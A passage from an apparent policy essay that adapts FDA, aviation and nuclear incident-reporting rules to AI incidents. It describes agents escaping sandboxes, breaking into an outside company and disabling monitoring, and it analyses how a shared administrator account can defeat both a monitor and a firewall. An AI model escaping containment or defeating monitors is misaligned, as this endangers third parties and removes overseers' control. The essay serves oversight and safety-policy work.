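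| Only a lip swells, and it settles at home without treatment | No | The event is not serious, unless the doctor or the company judges otherwise |
| The brochure already lists angioedema of this severity with this drug | No | The reaction is expected, unless it is occurring at a meaningfully higher rate than the brochure gives |
| The patient is elderly and has a heart attack instead | Not on one case | Heart attacks are common at that age, so the company must compare rates between groups |
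| The doctor blames the drug, but the company finds no evidence that it was the cause | No | The company's judgement on cause decides |
| The doctor blames an insect sting, but the company finds evidence against the drug | Yes, within 15 days | The company's judgement on cause decides |
| The swelling blocks the airway and the patient nearly dies | Yes, within 7 days | The reaction is life-threatening |

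None of these answers depends on whether anyone was at fault. Even if an answer is "no", the company may still have to include the event in periodic reports.

The two rows about disagreement are the least comfortable, because the company has the most to lose and also decides whether its product is under suspicion. The FDA lets the company decide because the company sees data from every trial of the drug, while a doctor sees a few patients. That is a good reason to think the company knows more, but the company still has a conflict of interest.

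### Device malfunctions that hurt nobody

Medical device manufacturers follow a separate federal regulation, Part 803 of the same title of the code. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that one of its marketed devices may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again in the same device or a similar one that the manufacturer sells. The manufacturer usually has 30 calendar days to report after becoming aware of the event, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

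Suppose a hospital pump stops delivering a heart drug and its alarm fails to sound. A nurse happens to be in the room and replaces the pump, so the patient is unharmed. The manufacturer must still report the failure once it learns of it, because the next patient may be alone. It would not have to report a scratched casing that affected nothing else.

This rule makes it compulsory to report near misses. It requires no injury or finding of fault, since a malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. By contrast, the drug regulation's definition of "life-threatening" excludes a reaction that might have killed the patient only if it had been more severe.

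The word "likely" is open to interpretation, and FDA guidance narrows it with a presumption. Once a malfunction has caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the agency presumes that it is likely to do so again. The presumption ends only after two years without another such case. It doesn't apply to the first near miss of a new kind, so the manufacturer must estimate the likelihood itself.

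The duty to report malfunctions also depends on the manufacturer hearing about them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries connected with devices, but they may choose whether to report a malfunction that injured nobody, so the nurse with the faulty pump could replace it without telling anyone.

### The audit of cancer-trial reports

Companies sent the FDA's cancer office many urgent reports that did not meet the test for reporting drug events, despite the test's apparent precision. The office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014. Jonathan Jarow and other FDA officials audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and found that only 22 of them, or 14%, were informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016). A sample of that size puts the true share at roughly 9% to 20%, so a reviewer would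 have to read about five to eleven reports, on average, to find a useful one.

Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, adds that 38 of the 160 reports met all three criteria, but 16 of those concerned events that were anticipated in such patients, leaving 22. Meredith Chuk, another of the officials, told a conference that 54% of the uninformative reports concerned reactions already listed in the drug's safety information, and that in 50% the company had not determined whether the drug was the cause (*FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*, Oncology Practice Management, 2017). Chuk said the biggest problem was that real warnings had become much harder to detect. The reports also took up the time of trial doctors and of the boards that oversee research ethics.

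The audit shows that companies were not applying the threshold. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is right, because the auditors appear to have counted a report as informative largely when it satisfied the rule. They also examined only the reports companies had sent, so they could not say how many important events went unreported. Cancer trials are an extreme case because their patients are so ill that serious events unrelated to the drug are common. A trial in healthy volunteers would probably produce a higher share of useful reports.

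The officials blamed over-reporting on liability risks, unclear rules about when a pattern across many patients becomes reportable, and differences between countries. For example, the international guideline lets either the doctor's or the company's opinion about cause trigger a report, while the American rule relies on the company's alone. A company running one trial in several countries can avoid this conflict by reporting every event that anyone suspects the product caused.

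### What the FDA changed

The FDA had already rewritten its rule to reduce useless reports. An earlier version covered events "associated with the use of the drug". The agency first proposed to cover events for which a link to the drug "cannot be ruled out", a standard that almost any event in a sick patient would meet. The final rule of 2010 instead required evidence of a link, as Gouge explains in *NEW Draft Guidance*, a set of FDA slides. Under that rule, companies also had to judge common events in aggregate. Yet according to the audit, the number of reports per drug under study rose slightly after the rule was published.

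A better definition was therefore not enough. The agency began contacting companies individually with examples of their own uninformative reports, and planned a standard electronic format to help it sort and track reports. Chuk said companies that had invested in complying with the 2010 rule had drastically reduced the number of reports they sent, but the published account of the talk gives no figures.

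Patterns across many patients proved harder to assess. In most trials the company does not know who is receiving the drug, and comparing the groups early can bias the results. The FDA's 2015 draft guidance recommended that a special committee compare the groups regularly. Companies objected that repeatedly comparing many kinds of event would produce false alarms and endanger the trial. The 2021 draft dropped the committee and accepted a simpler method, in which the company predicts how often an event will occur across all patients and compares the two groups only if the overall rate goes well above the prediction. The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2025 with changes that further reduce the need for these comparisons (Federal Register, 2025). Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* that the three-part test did not change.

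### Proposals for adverse-event reporting in AI

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, make the most detailed case for bringing this kind of system to AI. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems in public health, transport and digital security. They recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events at first, such as security breaches and emergent malicious behaviour, and leaving the rest to voluntary reports, though the compulsory set could grow later. They suggest using the FDA's categories of severity, surprise and cause to choose the first compulsory events. They also suggest reporting AI failures through existing systems where one fits, so that a fault in an AI medical device would go to the FDA.

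The warning that broad criteria overwhelm a regulator fits the FDA's experience. But the audit suggests that restricting reports to severe events would not be enough. Chuk called seriousness the most straightforward of the three criteria, and the failures the auditors described involved the other two, cause and surprise.

A larger limitation is that Gailmard and colleagues propose a system for AI after deployment. Bommasani and colleagues likewise present adverse-event reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after its release. Such a system would have missed the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests. The FDA's trial rule is the better model here because it applies to products not yet approved for sale.

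The trial rule also covers tests that measure the bad outcome itself. If a trial measures deaths, the company reports them as the protocol describes and does not have to report each one urgently. It must still report a death urgently if evidence suggests that the drug caused it in an unexpected way, such as through an allergic reaction. An AI developer measuring a model's hacking skill could similarly leave successful attacks on its practice targets out of urgent reports, but it would still have to report an attack on a real company urgently. California's deception trigger has a similar exemption for evaluations but does not distinguish intended results from accidents.

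The seriousness criterion would work fairly well for AI if the law added digital outcomes, such as entry into an outsider's computers, to the medical ones. The most useful part to copy is the clause about treatment that prevents a worse outcome. The law could require a developer to report an event if someone had to shut down a model, cancel its passwords or warn another company to prevent a listed harm. An engineer can establish those facts from records. The clause would not cover the weekend escape described earlier, because nobody had to intervene.

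The duty to report animal findings could correspond, in AI, to a duty to report results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the regulation, a reportable animal finding would ordinarily lead to a safety-related change in the trial. Similarly, an AI test result could be reportable if it leads the developer to restrict a model or pause its use, as OpenAI did with an internal model in July 2026. This criterion is easy to verify, but it should not be the only trigger, because a company could then avoid reporting a result by not acting on it.

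### Unexpected, compared with which document?

The natural AI equivalent of the investigator's brochure is the developer's published risk assessment. A behaviour is expected if the assessment describes it at the severity and frequency the developer later observes. Otherwise it is unexpected, which shows that the assessment was incomplete.

The fact that an AI risk assessment mentioned a danger is a weak reason to excuse a report. The FDA wants the brochure to list only reactions that have occurred with the drug and that the drug probably caused, because a longer list would dilute the warnings. AI risk assessments often discuss dangers that no model has yet produced. A developer that wrote "the model may try to leave its test environment" could call the weekend escape expected. A more careful assessment would therefore reduce what the developer had to report.

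Requiring the same specificity as the drug rule would help, because a behaviour would then count as expected only if the developer had already observed it in that model, with the same consequences and at about the same rate. A general statement about leaving test environments would not cover a model that found a new flaw, reached the internet and tried to log in to a stranger's server.

Two differences between drug trials and AI development would remain. First, the FDA reviews a trial before it starts and patients must consent to known risks, so there is some basis for treating a listed reaction as accepted. No regulator has approved the risks in an AI developer's assessment, and the stranger who owns the server has not consented to them. Second, a prototype that the company never intends to release may have no published assessment. The drug regulation uses the trial plan when there is no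 brochure, but an AI developer's test plan may be private and hastily written.

A serious event should therefore be reportable even if the developer predicted it. An unexpected event could have a shorter deadline, or be reportable at a lower level of harm, because it suggests that the developer's safeguards are based on a mistaken understanding of the model.

### When a model and its tools act together

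A drug trial tests one product, and the company can compare patients who took it with patients who did not. An AI agent's actions also depend on its test environment, third-party software and instructions, and a change to any of these might prevent an incident. The weekend escape required a flaw in the sandbox, a model that could find it and an engineer who left the run unattended. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. If the legal test were whether "the model" caused such an event, a developer could always blame the environment.

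AI has one advantage over medicine in tracing causes. The FDA's 2021 guidance treats a reaction as stronger evidence against a drug if it returns when the patient takes the drug again. Doctors can rarely repeat a dangerous reaction, but a developer can rerun an agent many times in a closed copy of the environment. The developer can then swap in another model, fix the flaw or change the instructions, and see which change stops the behaviour. The results can mislead if the model behaves differently in the copy. The experiments may also take weeks, so their results belong in a follow-up report.

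The device rule's wording suits a first report about AI better than the drug rule's. A device maker must report if its product may have "caused or contributed to" the harm, and user error and poor design both count. Under similar wording, an AI developer would have to report if a model's action was one step in the events, and could determine later whether the model or the sandbox was more to blame.

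When several companies contribute to an event, it may also be unclear which one should report it. If a drug trial compares a new drug with another company's, the FDA requires the company running the trial to report unexpected serious reactions to the other company's drug too, because otherwise the agency might not hear about them. If AI law followed the same principle, whoever ran an agent would report what it did, even if the model or the faulty tool came from someone else. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, would have reported its July test of Anthropic's model. The principle is harder to apply when a developer offers its model to thousands of businesses, since the developer may never see how their tools contributed.

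### Single events and rising rates

Some AI events are like angioedema because a single case is informative. No comparison group is needed when a model copies its own weights to an outside server or switches off the system that monitors it. Other events are more like heart attacks in elderly patients. Agents may often test a blocked connection or write a misleading line in a log, and reporting every instance would recreate the FDA's problem of too many uninformative reports.

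Developers could use the prediction method in the FDA's guidance for these events. Before a round of testing, a developer would record how often it expected its agents to try a blocked connection. If it predicted 50 attempts in 10,000 runs and logged 120, it would have to investigate and perhaps report. A developer also has the advantage of knowing how many runs took place, so it can calculate a rate as well as a count. Gouge notes that the FDA does not wait for statistical significance, since many harmful events are too rare to reach it, and that it also expects companies to look at timing, possible mechanisms and related events.

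This is a promising translation, but several parts of it are shaky:

- **The prediction.** Drug companies can draw on past placebo groups and hospital records. A new model may have no close predecessor, and a developer could avoid reports by predicting a high rate. The FDA asks companies to document their reasoning and keep the plan open to inspection, and an AI regulator would need the same power.
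- **The count.** Better monitoring finds more attempts, so a rising rate may show only that the developer has started looking. A rule that punished the rise would discourage monitoring.
- **Independence.** One patient's heart attack does not normally cause another's. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board influenced each other, so their actions were closer to an outbreak than to separate cases.
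- **The interval.** The FDA's example of a reasonable schedule is a review every six months, or more often. OpenAI's agents went from their first note to the attack on Hugging Face in two months.

A monthly review would fit that pace better, with an immediate check when agents start to share information or methods. With more frequent reviews, some rates will cross the threshold by chance, a concern drug companies raised. This matters less for AI if crossing the threshold leads to a short notice and an internal investigation, because the developer is not running a blinded trial that an early look could spoil.

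### A malfunction test for safeguards

The device rule is the best starting point for events like the weekend escape, with one change. A malfunction is a failure to meet a specification, and nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose model. It is easier to specify what a safeguard should do. For example, a sandbox is supposed to have no internet access, and a monitor is supposed to raise an alert when an agent breaks out. The trigger could therefore be a safeguard failure that would be likely to cause or contribute to a listed harm if it happened again.

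That wording avoids the worst difficulty in applying California's deception trigger, which is judging how probable a disaster has become. Under the device test, a company assumes the failure happens again and estimates only what would follow. It must still decide what counts as the same failure happening again. If the weekend's events repeated exactly, the server would reject the same password and no harm would result. The device rule covers similar devices and future patients, and an AI rule should likewise cover the developer's other models, including more capable ones, and any setting in which the developer uses them.

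Which harms count matters as much. If only death or serious injury counted, as in the device rule, a developer could reasonably say that an agent loose on the internet would probably injure nobody. The weekend escape would be reportable if entry into an outsider's computers counted, because the agent had already tried a password on one server and the next server might accept it. The device rule's presumption would strengthen the case for reporting. After agents used holes in OpenAI's isolation to break into Hugging Face, a regulator could presume that a similar hole is likely to lead to another break-in, and the developer would have to produce evidence that it would not.

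## Reporting events that caused no harm: aviation and nuclear power

In autumn 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, began its descent too early because the crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. It narrowly missed a mountaintop and landed safely. The airline told its own pilots what had happened but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces American aviation's confidential reporting system to those two flights.

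Under the device rule, the test is what would follow if a malfunction happened again. Aviation and nuclear regulators apply a slightly different test to events that hurt nobody. They assess how much still stood between the event and a disaster. Aviation investigators do this by judging the defences that remained, and the American nuclear regulator calculates a probability.

### Aviation's serious incidents

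Aviation requires reports of listed events and accepts voluntary reports of nearly everything else. The most severe compulsory category short of an accident is the "serious incident". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines this in Annex 13 to its founding convention as an incident with "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". For a crewed aircraft, the incident must also happen between the time somebody boards to fly and the time everyone has left.

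The annex's guidance gives investigators a method for judging "high probability", which would be hard to apply on its own. As AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident investigation authority, describes it, the investigator considers whether the incident could credibly have escalated into an accident, and then whether the remaining defences were "effective" or "limited". They were effective if several would have had to fail together for an accident to happen. They were limited if few or none remained, or if only luck prevented the accident. An incident is serious if an accident was credible and the defences were limited.

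The investigator considers the number and robustness of the defences that worked and of any later ones still in place, and ignores those that failed. Defences include the crew's training, air traffic control, alarms and the aircraft's backup systems.

*Identification of serious incidents*, a set of ICAO training slides by Desjardin, describes an Airbus A320 approaching Paris in May 2022. The crew had the wrong air pressure setting, 1011 instead of 1001, so the aircraft was nearly 300 feet lower than its altimeters showed. A ground-based altitude alarm went off, and the crew abandoned the approach at low height without having seen the runway. They came in too low on the second attempt and set off the alarm again, but they saw the runway, corrected their path and landed. Nobody was hurt. The French authorities classed it as a serious incident, which fits the method, because hitting the ground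 was a credible outcome and little remained to prevent it apart from the alarm and the crew's eyesight.

ICAO adds a list of examples to the method. The version in *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), the European law on accident investigation, includes near collisions that required an avoidance manoeuvre and flights that narrowly avoided hitting the ground. AAIA notes that events not on the list can also be serious, and that a listed event may not be serious if effective defences remained.

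This leaves room for evasion. According to an Australian paper for ICAO, countries decide for themselves which incidents to classify as serious, so some are not investigated and their lessons are lost. The paper cites a suggestion that every ICAO state investigates too few incidents. Countries can save money by not investigating, but they have no product to protect. An AI developer applying the same test to its own model does, so it would have a stronger motive to find that its defences had been effective.

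### Europe's wider list of occurrences

The EU's Regulation 376/2014 covers much more than serious incidents. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others have 72 hours to report any event they become aware of that is on a published list of those that may pose a significant risk to safety. If they report to their employer, the employer has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

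Member states may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that they learn about only from such a report, although national criminal law still applies. The regulation also restricts punishment by employers. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk.

A broad list produces many reports. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, processed 14,972 in 2025. The annual number has been rising since 2019, which FOCA attributes mainly to a better reporting culture. FOCA sorts the reports into five areas of risk and grades them by severity. The compulsory list does not require the person reporting to judge how close an event came to being an accident, because the regulator does that afterwards, with thousands of other reports for comparison.

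### Confidential reports to NASA

In the United States, anyone can voluntarily report an actual or potential aviation safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. NASA's staff remove whatever could identify the reporter. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as a receipt, and keep no copy of that part.

The receipt has some legal value. Suppose a pilot climbs through an assigned altitude by mistake, and a controller notices and tells the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. The FAA can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all these conditions hold:

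- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action in the preceding five years;
- the pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

This waiver, usually called immunity, removes only the penalty, and the finding can remain on the pilot's record. The European rule protects people when the authority learns of a breach only from their report. The American waiver also applies when the FAA hears about the breach from somebody else, a difference that matters for AI. A pilot who suspects that a controller has noticed a mistake therefore has a good reason to report it quickly.

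NASA's voluntary reporting system does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, in both cases without removing the reporter's identity. The FAA may not use other reports for enforcement. Filing a voluntary report does not replace any compulsory report.

### Why NASA collects the reports

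The FAA started its safety reporting programme in April 1975 and had NASA take over collecting the reports that August. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun describes the conflict the FAA faced because it both writes the safety rules and punishes people who break them. A pilot who admitted a mistake to the FAA would have had to trust one part of the agency not to tell another. NASA has no power to suspend anyone's certificate, and the FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached confidentiality while managing the programme.

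The FAA pays for most of the system, but NASA funds the director's post itself to protect the system's independence, according to a NASA presentation (2017). In the same presentation, NASA describes the system as a way to learn and to detect weak signals of trouble, and states that it is not for enforcement or whistleblowing. An employee who believes that an employer is hiding a danger needs a different kind of legal protection.

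An AI reporting system could copy aviation's separate collector fairly easily, but anonymity would be harder to copy. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report that 1,200 agents had set up a message board during a hacking test would identify OpenAI to anyone in the industry, even if the collector deleted the name. The collector would have to publish the flaw without the circumstances of the incident, or wait until it could combine reports from several companies.

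The waiver also protects individuals from the regulator, whereas AI reporting laws put the duty to report and most of the penalties on companies. A company could reasonably receive a similar waiver for an inadvertent breach that it reported within ten days, with the same exclusions. The five-year condition would need some thought, because although a pilot who breaks a rule twice in five years may be careless, a company running millions of agents will probably have several inadvertent breaches in that time however careful it is.

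### Ten thousand reports a month

NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one alert for every 280 reports. According to the FAA's programme rules, fewer than 20% of reports go into the system's database.

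Few of the reports NASA receives lead to an alert, which the FDA's cancer office would consider a poor yield. But NASA employs specialists to read every report and passes on only what matters. It also uses ordinary reports to study recurring problems, so a report can be useful without leading to an alert.

Even so, a single system does not capture every incident. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They also cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the FAA's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%. Few AI incidents leave physical evidence as obvious as a dead bird on a runway, so a smaller share of them is likely to reach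 any reporting system.

### Evidence that the reports make flying safer

NASA credits the system with contributing to several major changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other. The others are the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and collision-avoidance equipment that warns pilots about other aircraft. These claims come from an anniversary account by NASA, which runs the system, and each change also had other causes. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

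A recent case in California shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of reports. According to Argus' *PRISM SafetyWire* (2026), a trade newsletter, pilots had reported six near midair collisions at Burbank Airport to NASA since January 2021. The FAA lowered the traffic pattern at nearby Van Nuys by 200 feet, saw fewer collision alerts in preliminary results, and made the change permanent in January 2026. The pilots' reports identified the right danger, but the FAA was also using AI tools to search traffic data for crowded areas and may have acted on those findings.

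The number of reports is no better as a measure. AIN (2025) reported that the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a separate voluntary programme, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Violations fell from six to none over the same months. That could mean safer flying, but the foundation warned that employees might have stopped taking part, and reports through other channels had stayed high. FOCA, by contrast, treats the rise in its own total as a good sign.

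The two flights of 1974 are still the most persuasive evidence. Six weeks before the crash, people at one company had the warning and understood it, but the pilots who needed it worked for another company. The case shows how reporting could prevent an accident, though not how many accidents it prevents.

### One, four or eight hours for a nuclear plant

Nuclear operators have much less time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires them to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event.

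| Time allowed | Examples of reportable events |
|---|---|
| One hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's technical specifications under a rule that permits this in an emergency |
| Four hours | The specifications require a shutdown and the operator begins one; a running reactor trips without this being planned; the operator plans a news release about an event affecting health, safety or the environment |
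| Eight hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; the plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly reduces safety; a fault could have prevented a safety system from doing its job |

None of these events has to involve an injury or a leak to be reportable. The departure from the specifications is lawful by definition, but the operator must still report it within an hour. The news-release trigger is worth copying because nobody can dispute whether it has occurred. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI, the company would have had to report to a regulator within four hours of deciding to publish its role in the Hugging Face breach, regardless of what its lawyers thought about catastrophic risk.

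The rule does not require operators to report the failure of a single component under the safety-function trigger if backup equipment in the same system was working and could have done the job. They also need not report a reactor trip or the start of a safety system if it was part of a planned test. But as an event develops, they must immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". An equivalent duty for AI developers would cover much of what has alarmed their own engineers.

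According to an NRC inspection document, the short deadlines are for events in which the agency may have to act at once to protect the public, or needs accurate information because the public is worried. Many events also require a written report, generally within 60 days, which starts the process of learning from them.

The NRC has tried to cut low-value notices more than once. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended the rules partly to remove reports of little safety significance. In *Proposed Rule* (June 2024), Furstenau asked the commissioners to approve a proposal to eliminate some of the non-emergency criteria. The one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines were still in the rule in July 2026, and the Code of Federal Regulations repeats them for reactors licensed under the new Part 53 framework. The agency is rewriting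 many of its other regulations under an executive order, and that work could still change the notification rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows final rules scheduled into 2027.

### Calculating how close an event came

The NRC reviews the written reports to find accident precursors. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate the probability that damage to the reactor core would have followed the event. They leave out the probability of the event itself because it has already happened.

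The calculation takes one of two forms. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance and any equipment that failed with it. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

increase in core damage probability = probability with the fault − probability without it

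A broken backup generator can therefore count even if the plant never needed it. Analysts consider how likely the plant was to lose outside power during the months when the generator would not have started.

The basic cut-off for a precursor is a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶). An "important" precursor reaches one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and a "significant" precursor reaches one in 1,000 (10⁻³) and is used in the NRC's reports to Congress. To keep ordinary reactor trips from filling the list, the NRC raises the basic cut-off for disturbances at plants where an uncomplicated loss of normal cooling carries a risk higher than one in a million.

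In 2024, American nuclear plants issued 165 written reports. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). They found nine precursors among the 24, and a tenth through an inspection at a plant that had filed no report. Six of the ten were faults that affected backup diesel generators for about three to nine months. The most alarming event in a control room is not always the one that came closest to disaster. For example, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana tripped the reactor and took 41 minutes to put out, but its calculated probability of core damage was six in a million, below that plant's cut-off for a precursor.

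Hunter's figures are also relevant to whether lawbreaking is a good test. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, about half came from inspection findings. The rest came from separate analyses, which the NRC does in several situations, including when inspectors have found no deficiency in the operator's performance. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC concluded that a generator's failure did not result from any such deficiency. It found a minor violation in the maintenance instructions but could not directly attribute the failure to it. The failure still counted as a precursor at both of the plant's reactors, with a probability of one in 100,000 at one and half that at the other.

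Two of the 74 events accounted for about 65% of the total calculated risk. A regulator that ranks events by risk can give most of its attention to a few, but it needs reports of all of them to identify those few.

### Davis-Besse

In February 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were inspecting the steel lid of the reactor vessel during a refuelling shutdown. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten a cavity in the lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the cooling water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

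The lining held, so there was no accident. Later that year the operator found two more faults that had existed since the plant was built. Loose coatings and debris could have blocked the sump from which emergency pumps draw water after a leak, and debris in that water would have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combined the three faults over a single year. In its most dangerous sequence, a large hole opens in the vessel and the blocked sump then starves the pumps. The main inputs were:

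- a large loss of coolant during the year: 0.03, against a normal figure of 0.000005;
- a blocked sump after such a loss: 0.2;
- failure of the operators to recover from the blockage: 0.8.

Multiplied together, these come to about 0.005. Other sequences brought the total increase to 0.006, or six in 1,000, which made the event a significant precursor. Assessed separately, the sump and pump faults mostly added a risk of a few in a million, with a higher range for the sump, and the damaged lid added more than one in 10,000. The combination was far more dangerous because the damaged lid made a leak much more likely and the other two faults disabled the equipment meant to deal with one. Reporting and judging each fault separately would have understated the risk.

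The figure is approximate. The NRC relied on experts' judgement to estimate how the cavity had grown and could not give a normal margin of error for the total, so it tested different assumptions instead. The estimate ranged from a few in 1,000 to several in 100, depending on the assumed chance of a blocked sump. Every estimate in that range was above the cut-off for a significant precursor, so the uncertainty did not affect the classification.

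The analysis appeared almost three years after the discovery, so it could not have triggered the report. The report didn't need it, because an engineer can recognise a lid that damaged as a seriously degraded safety barrier without calculating anything. AI laws that require a developer to find "materially increased catastrophic risk" before it reports make the company do the regulator's analysis first.

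Davis-Besse also shows that reporting is not enough unless people act on what is reported. Shared experience did lead to the discovery. Operators had found cracked nozzles at other plants, and the NRC then issued a bulletin in August 2001 that led to the inspection. But the discovery came late, after several warning signs. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, rust and boric acid had clogged filters, acid deposits had built up on air coolers, and a photograph taken in 2000 showed large deposits on the lid. An NRC task force judged the near miss preventable. Its reasons, summarised in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, included the failure of the NRC, the owner and the industry to follow up on relevant experience, and the NRC's failure to put together information it already had.

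### The same calculation for an escaped agent

Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and reaches the developer's internal network. Two safeguards remain to prevent a break-in at another company: a monitor that should stop the run and a firewall that should block outside connections. Assume, using invented numbers, that in this situation the monitor fails 10% of the time and the firewall 5%.

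The escape has happened, so its probability is 1. If the developer also multiplied by the one-in-100 chance it had originally given to an escape, it would understate the risk by a factor of 100. The calculation should still include the chance that the monitor would fail, even though it stopped the agent. The NRC did the same at Davis-Besse, where it counted the chance that the lining would fail even though it had held.

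What remains is the chance that both safeguards fail, and this depends on whether they fail for the same reasons.

| Relationship between the failures | Calculation | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |
| When the firewall fails, the monitor fails half the time | 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Whatever defeats the firewall also defeats the monitor | 1 × 0.05 | 0.05 |

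The chance that both safeguards fail cannot exceed 0.05, the chance that the better one fails. Within that limit, a common cause can make the event up to ten times as dangerous. Such causes are easy to find in a computer network. If one administrator account controls both the firewall and the monitor, an agent that obtains its password can switch both off. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster in July 2026, and the company later admitted that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring.

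The chance of a break-in also grows with the number of escapes. If a developer had 50 escapes like this in a year, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 22% at a probability of 0.005 per escape and 92% at 0.05. A regulator could anticipate a break-in only if it heard about each escape, not just about break-ins.

### Why the nuclear numbers do not transfer

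The independent result, 0.005, happens to be close to the figure for Davis-Besse, but the similarity is meaningless because a break-in is far less serious than a damaged reactor core and the inputs to the AI calculation are made up.

The NRC has a computer model of each plant showing which combinations of failures lead to core damage. It also has decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. AI developers have no equivalent, and Wei and Heim describe the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as still immature. Nobody has agreed on a list of the ways an escaped agent could cause a catastrophe, or even on a single outcome to calculate. Most safeguards also lack a long record of success and failure, and a record from last year's models may not apply to this year's.

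A deeper difference is that an agent, unlike a valve, may try one route after another until it finds one that works. The chance that a firewall holds therefore depends on the agent's skill, the time it has and whether other agents are helping it. A firewall that fails 5% of the time against a weaker model could fail close to 100% of the time against a stronger one. Separate runs are also not independent if the agents share what they find.

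Developers can measure some of the inputs, such as how often the monitor misses an escape attempt, by having a model try known kinds of escape in a closed copy of the network. These tests are worth running, but they only cover attacks that somebody has thought of. If a law set a numerical cut-off now, developers would be estimating most of the numbers themselves, and a company that wanted an estimate below one in 1,000 could usually find assumptions that gave that result.

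### Counting the safeguards that remain

A regulator can use the structure of precursor analysis without calculating probabilities. Aviation already does this by classing defences as effective or limited, and nuclear law comes closer to counting safeguards. A rule for facilities that handle nuclear fuel, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the operator to report within one hour when none of the safeguards in an analysed accident sequence remains available and reliable. The operator doesn't need to calculate a probability at that point because it had to list the sequences and their safeguards beforehand.

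An AI developer could follow a similar procedure:

1. Before a test, list the safeguards between the agent and each harm the law names, such as entry into an outsider's computers.
2. After an event, cross out every safeguard that failed, was switched off or could not have acted in time.
3. Count safeguards as one if a single flaw, password or mistake could defeat them together.
4. Leave out any safeguard that the developer has not tested against a model of similar ability.
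5. Report the event if no more than one safeguard remains.

In the example above, the monitor and the firewall count as two safeguards if they are independent, so the escape would fall just short of requiring an individual report. If one administrator account controls both, they count as one and the developer must report the escape. The rule therefore accounts for the common cause, which is the most important fact in the calculation, without requiring anyone to decide whether the probability is 0.005 or 0.05.

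The imaginary weekend escape described earlier is an easier case, because none of the developer's own defences prevented the login attempt. The sandbox failed, and the time limit and Monday's log review came too late. The outside server's password check did work, and an aviation investigator might count it as a defence. But the developer had not tested it or even known about it, and the next server might have had a weaker one.

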